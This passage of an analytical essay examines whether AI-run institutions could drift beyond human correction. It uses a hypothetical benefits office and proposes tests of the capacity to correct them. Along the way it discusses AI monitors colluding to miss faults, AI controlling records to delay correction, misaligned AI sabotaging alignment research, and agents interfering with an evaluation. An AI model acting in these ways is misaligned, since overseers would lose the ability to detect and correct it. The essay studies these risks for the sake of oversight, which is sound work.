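Delaying the correction of one organisation would take much less power. A benefits office AI that aimed only to keep abandoned claims out of the statistics could do so by controlling the office's records, and would have no reason to dominate anyone. Courts, journalists, parliament and other governments would remain free to act, and the divergence would be uncorrectable only if none of them could correct it. Nothing in the 2026 evidence comes close to that, so this mechanism alone could lead to an uncorrectable divergence, but not with present AI systems.

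Partial control is a more immediate danger, because delaying correction gives the other mechanisms time to work. If AI-written records hid the harm, the office might become too costly to stop, or lose its experienced caseworkers, before anyone knew it needed correcting. If each time unit in Battu's example of heavy AI use were a year, a delay as long as the one over Horizon would be more than twice as long as the window in that example.

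## The argument that correction would come too late

The four mechanisms can strengthen each other. For example, while AI-written records hide the harm in the benefits office, the supplier keeps earning money, some of which it could spend persuading ministers that an audit is unnecessary. Without an audit, the harm would stay hidden.

| Mechanism | How it can strengthen the others |
|---|---|
| Loss of human skills | Fewer people can check the AI's records, and a substitute takes longer to prepare |
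| Dependence of critical services | The government has to keep paying the supplier, and staff get no chance to practise without the AI |
| Resistance by those who benefit | Lobbyists oppose audits, training budgets and second suppliers |
| AI control over the means of correction | Evidence arrives later, so the other three have longer to develop |

These effects also provoke opposition. Every evicted claimant is a potential witness, and a supplier's high profits attract rivals. Whether the four mechanisms eventually prevent correction depends on whether they are stronger than this opposition.

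### Disempowerment spirals

*Disempowerment spirals* (Douglas and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) describes a general pattern in which a continuing threat reduces someone's capacity to respond to it. The weaker response lets the threat grow, which reduces their capacity further. The main example is a city that slowly falls under the control of organised crime. The gang intimidates witnesses, corrupts the police and becomes so feared that nobody speaks out, so it never has to overpower the city's institutions. Douglas and Cotton-Barratt offer this as a possible explanation for why people don't just stop something once it gets bad enough.

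They divide the capacity to respond into reasoning (noticing a problem and working out what to do), implementation (doing it) and, for groups, coordination. In the benefits office, misleading records would damage reasoning, the loss of caseworkers would damage implementation, and a quarrel between regions over who should pay for a replacement would damage coordination. Such damage usually weakens the response to other threats too, as when people with HIV die of infections that a healthy immune system would have controlled. An office that lost its caseworkers because of one badly chosen target would also struggle with an unrelated software fault.

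The spiral has a critical threshold, beyond which the victim can't regain control without outside help. Douglas and Cotton-Barratt think the spiral typically crosses it well before the victim is at its weakest. They therefore recommend paying less attention to how a catastrophe would end and more to containing small problems quickly.

*Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* acknowledges that it has no tight argument that most threats to humanity's survival would cause such spirals. Its examples are mostly cases in which the response failed, but many threats make their targets stronger. A commenter on the LessWrong version pointed out that governments neglected airport security before the September 11 attacks and overreacted afterwards. A threat causes a spiral only if it destroys capacity faster than people build more in response.

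### Six claims about economy, culture and state

Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to whole societies. Their argument for gradual disempowerment has six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because these systems need human work and thought.
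3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect each other, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift together, people will probably lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and might eventually be unable to survive.

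The second claim is hard to test because no society has ever been able to do without people. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that institutions will keep each other in check because of the fifth claim. One institution's attempt to fix another can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state protected people from harmful AI-made media by deciding what anyone could publish, it would gain power over what voters know. If voters gained more direct power over the state, harmful ideas in the culture would affect the law more easily. Every institution also has the same reason to replace people with AI, so all of them may weaken together.

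In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit complains that critics play a shell game, handing each problem to another institution to solve. They expect the state to redistribute money if people lose their jobs, culture and democracy to restrain the state, and economics or government to fix the culture. Each answer is reasonable alone, but the economy, the state and culture may all need help at the same time.

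Tom Davidson, a researcher who wrote a long critique of the paper, asked why the three domains wouldn't keep each other in good condition, since they start that way. A simple calculation with invented figures helps to show what the answer depends on. Suppose each domain corrects 30% of its own drift every year, takes on a fraction *c* of the average drift in the other two, and gains one new point of drift because AI is cheaper than people. If all three start alike, the drift in each settles at

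1/(0.3 − c)

With no influence between domains, drift settles at 3.3 points. If *c* is 0.2, it settles at 10, and if *c* is 0.3 or more, it never stops growing. But if AI added no new drift each year, a society that started with none would never develop any, whatever the value of *c*. Mutual influence can make a modest drift grow without limit, but something else has to start it. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, drift starts with the incentive to replace people, which every domain shares.

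Critics often complain that accounts of gradual disempowerment never identify the critical factors. The calculation suggests three: how fast institutions correct themselves, how strongly they affect each other, and how strongly AI pushes them off course. Nobody has measured any of these for a whole society, and Kulveit and colleagues list where any thresholds lie as an open research question.

### Sahoo's reversibility threshold

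In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) tried to estimate when the process would happen. Policy myopia is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slower problems. Sahoo expects AI systems that select news for the attention it attracts to make this worse. Emergencies would use up the money and analysts needed for prevention. Institutions would then get worse at making their own decisions and leave more of them to AI.

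Sahoo's *reversibility threshold* is the point beyond which institutions can't rebuild this ability through their normal processes. Rebuilding it might still be physically possible, but Sahoo expects that institutions would have to sacrifice so much to do it that those competing with AI would never choose to.

The dates come from simulation. Without countermeasures, the simulated institutions reach the threshold in 15 to 20 years. With standard ones, such as public registers for challenging AI decisions, they take 25 to 35. Changing the assumed rates of decline moves the date to anywhere from 8 to 50 years. The equation for human capacity, C, is

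Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ(1 − 0.08Dₜ − 0.09Uₜ)

D is the share of decisions that people delegate to AI. U is 1 in years when people do not use their own capacity and 0 otherwise. With full delegation and no practice, capacity falls by 17% a year.

The equation contains no way to rebuild capacity. At best, capacity stays level, and if people keep delegating even a small fixed share of decisions, it eventually falls below any threshold above zero. The equation therefore guarantees a threshold at each rate of decline Sahoo tried (slow, medium and fast), but Sahoo took finding one at all three as evidence that the result is robust. Sahoo also reports that stronger reforms would let capacity recover, but this equation cannot produce a recovery.

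A historical check gives the argument modest support. By Sahoo's count, US federal spending on prevention, such as preparedness and long-term planning, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, adjusted for inflation, and did not recover when the economy did. Sahoo describes this as a fall from 86% to 52% of all federal spending, but the federal budget runs to trillions of dollars, so these must be shares of prevention and emergency spending combined. The figures suggest that governments can be slow to rebuild what they cut in a crisis, but not that they had become unable to rebuild it.

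### The argument in premises

These accounts share an argument that can be set out as follows:

1. AI-run systems come to diverge seriously from what people want.
2. Convincing evidence of the divergence is delayed.
3. Meanwhile, people's capacity to correct the systems falls.
4. It falls below what a correction needs before the evidence arrives.
5. No outside group keeps enough capacity to step in.
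6. Therefore, the divergence becomes permanent.

The argument does not require any AI system to resist correction, though resistance would make several of the premises more likely.

### Whether AI that follows instructions would diverge

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Davidson argues that the convincing accounts of people gradually losing power either depend on misaligned AI or leave a few people in power. If AI does what its owners want, people who own capital will still receive income from it, and AI can invest that income for them. The leaders of the top AI companies and of countries such as the United States and China would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control. Davidson guessed that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI was about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned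 AI.

Davidson also argued that handing decisions to AI is not bad in itself, because well-aligned AI might make better decisions than people. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) likewise allows that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems.

Kulveit replied in a comment, *Also very rough response*, that much depends on whom the AI is aligned to. A government's AI would probably serve the government as an institution rather than the people nominally in charge of it. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has almost no say in what it collects or how the money is used. Another commenter objected that English kings lost their power through rebellion, an execution and an overthrow, which looks more like a violent AI takeover than a gradual drift.

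Commenting on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, Steve Byrnes proposed a pessimistic "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", though he was unsure whether to believe it. On this view, AI that satisfies people's preferences will not give them wisdom they lack. If a minister would rather not hear that a popular policy is failing, an obedient adviser may not mention it. In a reply to Davidson, one of the paper's authors worried that safe AI might perform so much worse that competition would keep firms from using it.

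Other readers complained that the paper gave no clear steps. One asked for a simple story in which every step was plausible and AI systems, rather than shareholders or dictators, ended up in power. This reader wanted to know how the shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why no politician could win by promising to feed people instead of building gold statues to AI gods.

Davidson sketched a story of this kind. About twenty leading AI companies compete in several rival blocs. People gradually come to think it fair for AI systems to spend some resources on goals of their own, and most prefer flattering AI to truthful AI. To keep up, everyone has to use systems that keep more than 99% of the value they produce for their own purposes. By then there are hundreds of people who could stop this, but many of them deny that anything is wrong, and they do not trust each other enough to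 make a deal. Davidson found the story more convincing than expected but still unlikely, because it requires an enormous change in culture.

The first premise can be true without anything so strange. The AI helped the operators of the benefits office get the better figures they wanted. Human-run institutions have often gone wrong in the same way, so it is easy to believe that some AI-run systems will diverge seriously. A divergence that is bad for nearly everyone is much more speculative, and Davidson's objections apply mainly to that possibility.

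### People who already distrust AI

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, doubts that AI could impoverish most Americans for long while the US remains a democracy (*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, 2026). He notes that fear or dislike of AI unites voters in both main parties. If AI caused widespread economic pain, the government would have to respond. The votes against data centres in November 2026 suggest that this dislike can affect decisions.

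But a minister can't tell from general distrust of AI that the benefits office is driving away its sickest applicants. People also may not feel they are losing anything. One commenter on the disempowerment spirals post observed that disempowerment can feel like empowerment, because someone can now type a simple instruction and receive a finished video or research report. Kulveit and colleagues add that the economy might grow quickly while people lose influence over it.

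In armed forces, control may decline so subtly that nobody detects it until people have given up their authority, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Sahoo suggests that official complaint procedures could add to the delay through "legitimacy laundering". The ability to challenge AI decisions would reassure the public, which would not notice that the auditors were also AI systems and that almost no challenge succeeded.

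Barak compares the quick response to COVID-19 with the slow response to climate change. COVID-19 killed identifiable people within weeks, while the harm from climate change is spread over decades and politically disputed. The harm from the benefits office is more like that of climate change, because it is slow to appear and hard to trace. A long delay before convincing evidence emerges is therefore plausible for scattered harms, but much less plausible for an AI failure that shuts down an airport.

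Distrust could also undermine the argument, which assumes that people will wait for convincing evidence. Voters might demand human caseworkers simply because they dislike being judged by a machine, and they might force out some AI systems that worked well.

### AI that helps people correct other AI

People's capacity to correct a system depends partly on their tools, which AI could improve. Barak points out that nobody can hide wrongdoing from an AI auditor by burying it in documents. People could also show the auditor secret files and erase its memory afterwards, so it could have far more access than a human auditor. Such an auditor might have found the pattern in the benefits office within weeks.

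Barak's proposal depends on models having what he calls bounded misalignment, meaning that they may misunderstand a task or cheat at it but don't secretly pursue an unrelated goal. A monitoring model would then have no reason to conspire with the model it monitors, and adding monitors would catch more faults. Three monitors that each missed 30% of faults independently would all miss the same fault less than 3% of the time. If they shared a hidden goal and colluded, the second and third would catch nothing the first had missed. Barak thinks present models fit this description but cannot rule out that more capable ones will scheme. Even narrow motives can cause trouble, as when OpenAI's agents interfered with an evaluation in July 2026.

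Davidson also doubts that mild misalignment would last. If AI systems were aligned well enough to make some progress on alignment research, millions of fast copies could make their successors better aligned, and those successors could do still better research. Badly misaligned systems might sabotage the research, but that would be AI seeking power rather than gradual drift. Kulveit replies that weaker AI will already have changed the companies and governments that build the stronger systems. Those institutions will decide whom the stronger systems serve, and by then their interests may have diverged from ordinary people's.

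The economist Tyler Cowen expected AI systems to check each other because American and Chinese systems are unlikely to collude. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, replies that the argument does not require collusion, and that competition between AI systems need not protect people any more than competition between humans protects monkeys. A rival AI helps people only if someone rewards it for doing so, for instance by paying a second supplier to find abandoned claims.

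Cowen also asked when humans had ever been in control. Mowshowitz grants that no single body has steered events, but says that when a system failed people badly enough, they could eventually change or replace it. The third premise is that people will lose this power. That is more convincing if people have to act unaided than if they have AI tools they trust. AI could make correction easier as long as people can choose what the auditor examines and dismiss the supplier.

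### Whether slow decline leaves time for repairs

Davidson thinks a gradual problem will be easier to solve once it has begun, because people will understand it better and have powerful AI to help them. They could also make partial repairs, such as retraining a few caseworkers after each scandal.

Adding repairs to Sahoo's equation shows how much they might matter. In this example, capacity starts at 100 and falls by 17% a year because people delegate every decision and never practise. Correction becomes impossible below 20. The threshold and the repair figures are invented.

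| Capacity restored each year | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 points | Capacity falls below 20 in about 9 years |
| 3 points | Capacity falls below 20 in about 19 years |
| 4 points | Capacity settles at about 23.5 and never falls below 20 |

Repairs worth three points a year only delay the loss, while repairs worth four prevent it. So the fact that people will repair things as they go doesn't answer the argument unless their repairs also restore the capacity that a later correction would need. If the government compensated claimants after each scandal but trained no caseworkers, it would reduce the harm without restoring any capacity, and might make the problem seem less urgent.

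People might also misjudge how much they can still do without the AI. A commenter on the spirals post compared this to a bank failure, which develops slowly and then happens all at once. Nobody can be certain that an organisation can do something until it tries, so the regional government might learn that it can no longer run the office only when it switches the AI off.

The decline may also be gradual only compared with a sudden takeover. Mowshowitz thinks it might take just a few years. He quotes an early-2025 estimate by a researcher known as Davidad, who put human extinction 10 to 20 years away but an irrecoverable loss of control only one to five years away. Mowshowitz also worries that people may take steps nobody can undo, such as making very powerful models generally available, before they understand the problem.

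The estimates are guesses, and the evidence about real organisations isn't much better. Regulators took eleven years to replace LIBOR after the Barclays fine, and the first court judgment against Horizon came 19 years after the first reports. If an AI-run system took as long to correct, the fourth premise would be true for an organisation whose capacity ran out in ten years, but not for one whose capacity lasted thirty. No study has measured either period for an organisation run largely by AI.

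### Firms and countries that adopt AI more slowly

Some regions will keep their caseworkers longer than others. A region that still has caseworkers could lend staff to the region with the AI-run office, which weakens the premise that no outside group can help. Comparing the two regions could also give officials evidence sooner. If far more seriously ill people received support in the region with caseworkers, officials would see a difference that the AI-run office's own statistics could not show.

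Kulveit and colleagues expect such differences to give limited protection. Countries that gave up the economic benefits of AI would fall behind, so the most powerful economies might be those where people had the least influence. Within a country, institutions that drifted first could use their money or power to change the others. Groups that drifted more slowly would still know how to manage without AI but would be too weak to intervene.

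This argument is more convincing for armies and exporters than for public services. A country with a weaker army might be conquered, but a region that keeps its caseworkers only pays more for each claim. Outsiders also haven't always needed economic power to correct a failing system. Courts and Parliament cleared the sub-postmasters because they had legal authority over the Post Office. The fifth premise holds only if every body with such authority loses its capacity or its independence, in slow-moving countries as well as fast ones.

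Governments might also act together. Davidson expects this to be manageable, because only a few countries and companies lead in AI and they will deal with each other repeatedly. But in the essay's imagined scenario, one country's AI would have to examine the training data and code of the other country's AI before trusting a deal. A serious obstacle is that the other country might refuse, in case the inspecting AI passed on its secrets.

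In the discussion under Davidson's essay, one of Kulveit's co-authors added that the parties might never agree on how to share the gains from cooperating. Some leaders might also knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting their AI do as it pleased afterwards. If enough of them did, the rest would have to make similar bargains to keep up.

### From too late to permanent

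Even if all five premises are true, the divergence might not be permanent, because people could regain the capacity to correct it. Sienicki and Sienicki count human disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and will never again have a realistic means of restoring it. The argument therefore also needs the premise that people never regain the capacity to correct the divergence.

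Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to think correction would come too late. Even the worst governments in history relied on people, and they eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A fully automated system might not collapse for this reason, but it would still need electricity, computer chips and repairs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios in which people gradually lose influence, notes that these scenarios assume AI will keep progressing without interruption in the meantime. If institutions became bad enough at serving people, they might also become bad at keeping the power stations running, and a breakdown could give people another chance to correct the system.

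The conclusion needs every premise, so moderate doubts about each one add up quickly. If each of the six premises, including the added one, has a 70% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all six are true is only 12%. At 90% each, it is 53%. The higher figures are easier to defend if the four mechanisms strengthen each other, because a society that has already lost much of its capacity is then more likely to lose the rest.

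The argument depends most on its fourth premise, that people's capacity to correct the system will fall too low before the evidence arrives. If that premise is false, correction would be slow and expensive, but people have managed many corrections like that. Estimates of the timing depend mostly on models that nobody has fitted to a real AI-run organisation.

The fifth premise, that no outside group keeps enough capacity to correct the system, has the least evidence. Horizon counts against it, since outsiders eventually forced a correction. The argument that outsiders would fail next time relies on reasoning about a heavily automated world that does not yet exist. More direct evidence would be a case where courts, rival suppliers and neighbouring governments had all seriously tried to correct an AI-run system and failed.

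## How to tell whether correction is still possible

Even without evidence that its benefits office has drifted, the regional government could ask whether it would be able to correct the office. It would learn little from watching the office run normally. If caseworkers and AI together decide 98% of claims correctly, the caseworkers alone might get 90% right or only 50%, and the office's statistics would look the same in either case.

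A legal right to stop the system is also weak evidence that correction is still possible. A government that can end a contract with thirty days' notice may still have no replacement when the thirty days are up. The Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but it needed months to move its classified work away from Claude.

The office may also notice a threshold only after crossing it. In Battu's model, an organisation that gave up AI just too late looked at first much like one that gave it up just in time. But the government can set a minimum well above any plausible threshold without locating the threshold itself, and check regularly that the office meets it. For example, it could require that staff be able to decide all urgent claims within two weeks without AI.

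### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a general form of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission on motor cars in the 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with cars was dust from untarred roads.

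Better forecasts would reduce the guesswork in the early stage. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, described an attempt to test forecasting methods. He and his colleagues are training a language model only on text from before a date such as 1930, so that they can ask it about the 1940s and compare its predictions with what happened. They could then use the methods that worked best to ask a current model about the 2030s.

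Collingridge had little faith in forecasting and preferred technologies whose faults people could find quickly and correct cheaply. The dilemma is only a tendency, since people eventually replaced LIBOR and CFCs. Nobody can know in the first year what an AI-run benefits office will get wrong in its tenth, but the government can measure from the start how hard the office would be to change.

### A test for each mechanism

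The table sets out a possible test for each of the four mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Test | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of human skills | Staff decide a random sample of claims without AI, and a small group then retrains | Accuracy, speed and the weeks needed to regain the old standard |
| Dependence of critical services | One district switches the AI off for a week | Delayed payments, harm to claimants and the time until service is normal again |
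| Resistance by those who benefit | Officials list who could block each step of a correction, then time a small change that the supplier dislikes | Money at stake, power to block and months from decision to effect |
| AI control over the means of correction | Auditors try each lever with the AI disconnected | Which levers still work, and whether they are enough for a correction |

The office should report recruits' skills test results separately from those of experienced staff, because a good average could hide recruits who never learned to decide claims. Each round of the test would need about 200 claims to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%, by the usual statistical standard, and nearly 700 to have the same chance of detecting a fall to 85%.

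Familiar exercises can make people seem more skilled than they are. *Flightpath Management* (2022), from the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), notes that pilots know many of their hand-flown exercises well from repetition. These exercises may not measure their skill in other situations. The FAA suggests adding unexpected tasks, such as a visual approach from 20 miles out without the usual automated and air traffic guidance. The benefits office's exercises could similarly include claims that fall under a newly changed rule.

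Withdrawing the AI system temporarily as a rehearsal directly measures how much the office depends on it. Using the earlier figures, a week without the system across the region would leave 2,200 claims waiting. If the office could then handle 400 more claims a week than it received, clearing them would take five and a half weeks. In a district with a tenth of the claims, only 220 people would wait, and the government could pay them provisionally.

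A rehearsal like this would probably make withdrawing the AI look easier than it is. Staff know the date in advance, neighbouring districts can help, and a week is too short to reveal problems that take months to develop. An unplanned outage is a harsher test, but it is only informative if the organisation records how it coped. Where even a short withdrawal could kill people, as in a hospital, staff would have to run the fallback alongside the AI or practise in a simulation.

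Rehearsals also give staff some practice, but probably not enough. In a simulation by Park and colleagues with AI capability set at 0.90, final human capability was 0.127 if the AI never failed, 0.16 if it was unavailable 5% of the time and 0.346 if it was unavailable 25% of the time. If the model is roughly right, two weeks without AI each year would show the government how dependent the office was but do little to keep its caseworkers skilled.

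The power of those who would lose from a correction is harder to measure. *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues) proposes a compound measure of different groups' power to shape AI. The regional government needs a narrower measure. It could find out how much of the supplier's income depends on the contract, what the supplier spends on lobbying, and which officials, courts or unions could delay each step of a correction.

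Money alone is a poor guide, as the AI industry's defeats in the 2026 elections suggest. The government would learn more by making a small change that the supplier opposes, such as publishing the number of abandoned claims, and measuring how long it takes. If that took two years, a new payment system would probably take longer. A quick success would be less informative, because the supplier might give way on small matters and save its effort for a large one.

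To test whether people can still correct the system, auditors could disconnect it and try to reconstruct fifty old claims from the original letters. Engineers could try to get into the software without relying on the AI for access, and the treasury could try to pay a few claimants from its own list. Correction can still be possible if some of these attempts fail, as long as the methods that work are together enough to complete it. A similar test at Rogers might have revealed that the network staff needed for repairs depended on the same routers they would have to repair. The auditors should disconnect the system themselves, because asking the AI to stand aside would test only whether it cooperates.

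The four results are more useful separately than combined into one score, because success on one test cannot make up for failure on another. For example, a hundred skilled caseworkers could not pay anyone if only the AI had the claimants' bank details. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a single quantity, the "capability-control gap", which is the capability of AI systems minus people's capacity to control them, but they acknowledge that neither has an agreed measure. The gap's trend is also an unreliable guide to danger, since a widening gap might still leave an adequate safety margin and a constant one might already be dangerous.

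### Warnings from slower recovery

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for signs of an approaching tipping point in a system's ordinary fluctuations. The best-known sign is *critical slowing down*, in which a system takes longer and longer to recover from small shocks. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, review the method. Near a stable state, a small disturbance shrinks in proportion to

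e^(−rt)

where *r* is the recovery rate and *t* is time. As the system approaches a tipping point, *r* falls towards zero. Each shock has then only partly faded when the next arrives, so successive measurements become more alike (their autocorrelation rises) and the swings become wider (their variance rises). Researchers can look for both changes in existing data, without knowing what drives the system.

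Battu's model shows what an organisation might see. Close to its high stable level of capacity, the recovery rate is

r = 4sz(2z − 1)

where *s* is exploration and *z* is capacity. The table assumes small random shocks of constant strength and one measurement per time unit.

| AI use | Time to recover from half of a small loss | Autocorrelation | Variance, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 1 |
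| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.04 | 0.51 | 4.4 |
| 0.57 | 3.3 | 0.81 | 13.9 |

The tipping point is at about 0.583, so a large part of the change comes shortly before it. In more complicated systems, the signals may appear only very close to the tipping point, according to *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026).

Recovery can also slow down when there is no tipping point. In the version of Battu's model with an exponent of 1, people can reverse any decline, but the recovery rate falls from 3.25 without AI to 0.25 at full AI use. In that case, an office whose staff recovered thirteen times more slowly would need much longer to make a correction, but it would not be about to collapse.

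### Tipping points that give no such warning

An organisation that raised AI use from zero to 0.8 overnight, as in the earlier example, would pass its tipping point without any gradual slowing beforehand. Hastings and colleagues list seven kinds of tipping and note that almost all existing warning methods address only one, in which conditions change slowly and random disturbances are small. The others include sudden shocks, fast changes and unlucky runs of small disturbances. In some cases a system looks stable for years and then shifts although nothing outside it has changed recently. A benefits office that stopped taking trainees ten years ago might perform steadily until its last experts retired.

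Warnings can also come late when one system depends on another. Suppose the college that trains caseworkers declines slowly over decades and then collapses within two years, and the office fails during that collapse. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, find that warnings in such cases typically come on the timescale of the first system's collapse, so the government would have about two years' notice rather than decades. If only the office was close to tipping, monitoring the college would give no warning.

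Warnings of abrupt change have been unreliable in the field. Fang and colleagues describe a test by Burthe and colleagues on long-term counts of 55 groups of plants and animals in lakes and seas. For variance, 9% of the results were correct warnings, 53% were false alarms and 38% were abrupt changes without a warning. For autocorrelation, the figures were 13%, 47% and 40%. So about one in seven variance alarms and about one in five autocorrelation alarms were correct.

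A more recent paper, *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026), confirmed that standard models of a honeybee colony slow down before the colony collapses. Every indicator became statistically significant in a simulation covering 10,000 days, but that is about 27 years, too long for a beekeeper to wait. Temperature records from real hives also showed the expected trends, but these trends were poor at distinguishing the colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A fall in average temperature did slightly better, though it was not a good predictor either.

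Nobody appears to have applied these signals to dependence on AI. Park and colleagues suggested watching for them in measures of human skill but did not try it. Even an office that tested its staff every month would have only 120 measurements after ten years, and it would probably have replaced its AI several times in that period. The office would do better to track average unaided performance and compare recovery times across successive rehearsed withdrawals of the AI. Each rehearsal is a shock of known size and date, so the office would not have to infer its recovery rate from random fluctuations.

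### Manual flying

Aviation has some of the most developed practices for keeping people able to work without automation. Airline pilots fly by hand for only a small part of most flights, usually take-off and landing, and the FAA has identified the resulting loss of skill as a safety risk. It issued alerts about this in 2013 and 2017. The 2017 alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency*, advises airlines to let pilots practise flying by hand, including for whole departures and arrivals, on ordinary flights when conditions are suitable. Guidance from 2022 adds that airlines should plan how pilots regain their skill after an absence.

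The FAA's guidance on manual flying is not binding, although US rules require airlines to train pilots in certain hand-flown manoeuvres, such as recovering from a stall. The FAA also advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. Park and colleagues, who simulated people practising without AI one day in five, cite the FAA's alerts as a precedent for requiring people to do a fixed share of their work without AI. The precedent is weaker than they suggest, because the FAA lets the captain decide on each flight whether to fly manually.

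There is some evidence that practice matters. A document from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, quotes Haslbeck and Hoermann's finding that first officers on the A340, a long-haul aircraft, generally had more difficulty flying manually than those on the smaller A320. Long-haul crews make fewer landings, but the two groups may also have differed in other ways, and the comparison does not test the FAA's advice.

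The FAA later designed a one-time survey, partly to find out how airlines had adopted the 2017 alert. A survey of company policies can show whether airlines changed their rules, but finding out whether their pilots fly better would require comparing pilots' unaided performance at airlines that adopted the advice and airlines that did not. No such comparison seems to have been published.

### Exit plans for banks

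The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. A firm that buys a technology service for a critical or important function must have a plan for leaving the supplier without disrupting its business or harming its customers. It must identify alternatives, work out how to move the service and its data to another supplier or back in-house, and test the plan sufficiently. The contract must also require the supplier to keep the service running during a transition period.

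A similar rule for the benefits office would make the government answer some of the questions in the dependence test before it signed a contract. The requirement to test the plan is particularly valuable, since a firm could otherwise write a plausible plan and never discover that it doesn't work. Regulators will determine how demanding the tests are in practice. The existing rule is too recent for anyone to know whether firms can now leave critical suppliers faster.

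DORA mainly addresses dependence on a particular supplier. A bank could satisfy it by preparing to replace one company's AI with another's, even if no employee could do the work without AI. Even if each bank's plan were sound on its own, all the banks could name the same alternative supplier, which might not have the capacity to serve them all at once. A regulator could check for this by comparing the plans.

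### Attempts at an index of disempowerment

An index for a whole society would have to measure something much vaguer than how long it takes to leave a supplier. Duvenaud told Wiblin that Deger Turan, another of Kulveit's co-authors and the head of the forecasting platform Metaculus, was working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Duvenaud called this very hard because it requires defining what a group wants and what would have happened if it had wanted something else. An easily counted figure, such as the share of people with jobs, might not be the right measure. In July 2026, Metaculus listed three indexes, on the spread of AI, readiness for human-level AI and threats to US democracy, but none on gradual disempowerment.

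The public dashboard *Tracking AI Influence* aims to collect indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society. Such indicators are easier to collect than evidence of whether people could manage without AI, but they cannot replace that evidence.

The most explicit formula is in *Memetic Capture* (2026), which proposes a Cultural Human Influence Index with four parts:

- the share of widely consumed culture that people mainly created
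- the share of decisions about distributing it that people make
- how much people interact with each other rather than with AI
- how diverse AI-made and AI-selected culture is, compared with what people produce

The index is a weighted average of the four parts, so it can hide the loss that matters most. With equal weights, a country with perfect scores on three parts would score 0.75 even if AI made every decision about what people saw. Each country would also set its own weights, so a government could improve its score by giving less weight to whatever it was losing. Publishing the lowest score beside the average would make both problems easier to spot.

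### The cost, and competitors who don't pay it

Measuring the ability to correct a system takes much less work than preserving it. Two rounds of 200 claims a year would take the office's caseworkers about half a week and cover about 0.3% of the 156,000 claims it decides annually. Keeping everyone in practice could mean working without AI one day a week. Park and colleagues estimate that an AI-free day would reduce that day's productivity by about 20%, or 4% of a five-day week. In the benefits office, where the AI is nearly four times as fast as the caseworkers, it would reduce the week's decisions by about 15%. Practice can also be risky. According to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*, European guidance from June 2025 recommends that pilots assess the risk adequately when manual flying is involved.

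A firm that pays these costs may lose business to one that doesn't. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with fully autonomous AI. A team could be more efficient than unaided workers even if its output no longer reflected its human members' values. Customers who saw only the price and quality of the work would have no reason to avoid such a team. Duvenaud expects governments to face the same pressure. He thinks politicians will promise to keep people involved, but competition will make the promises ineffective.

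This objection is strong against voluntary practice that reduces output by 15%, but weak against a test that reduces it by 0.3%. A common rule also removes much of the disadvantage. DORA, for example, binds every bank in the EU, though not their competitors elsewhere. A public benefits office has no competitors. Its difficulty is that the finance minister sees the cost this year and may have left office before anyone needs the caseworkers.

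Competition can even favour organisations that prepare. Delta lost heavily because it recovered from the CrowdStrike failure more slowly than other airlines. Park and colleagues mention that militaries train for degraded conditions, in which soldiers work without equipment they normally rely on. Armies accept the expense because an enemy may try to disable that equipment. The incentive is weaker when an AI system rarely fails and no one is trying to disable it, so people may be least prepared to replace the most reliable systems.
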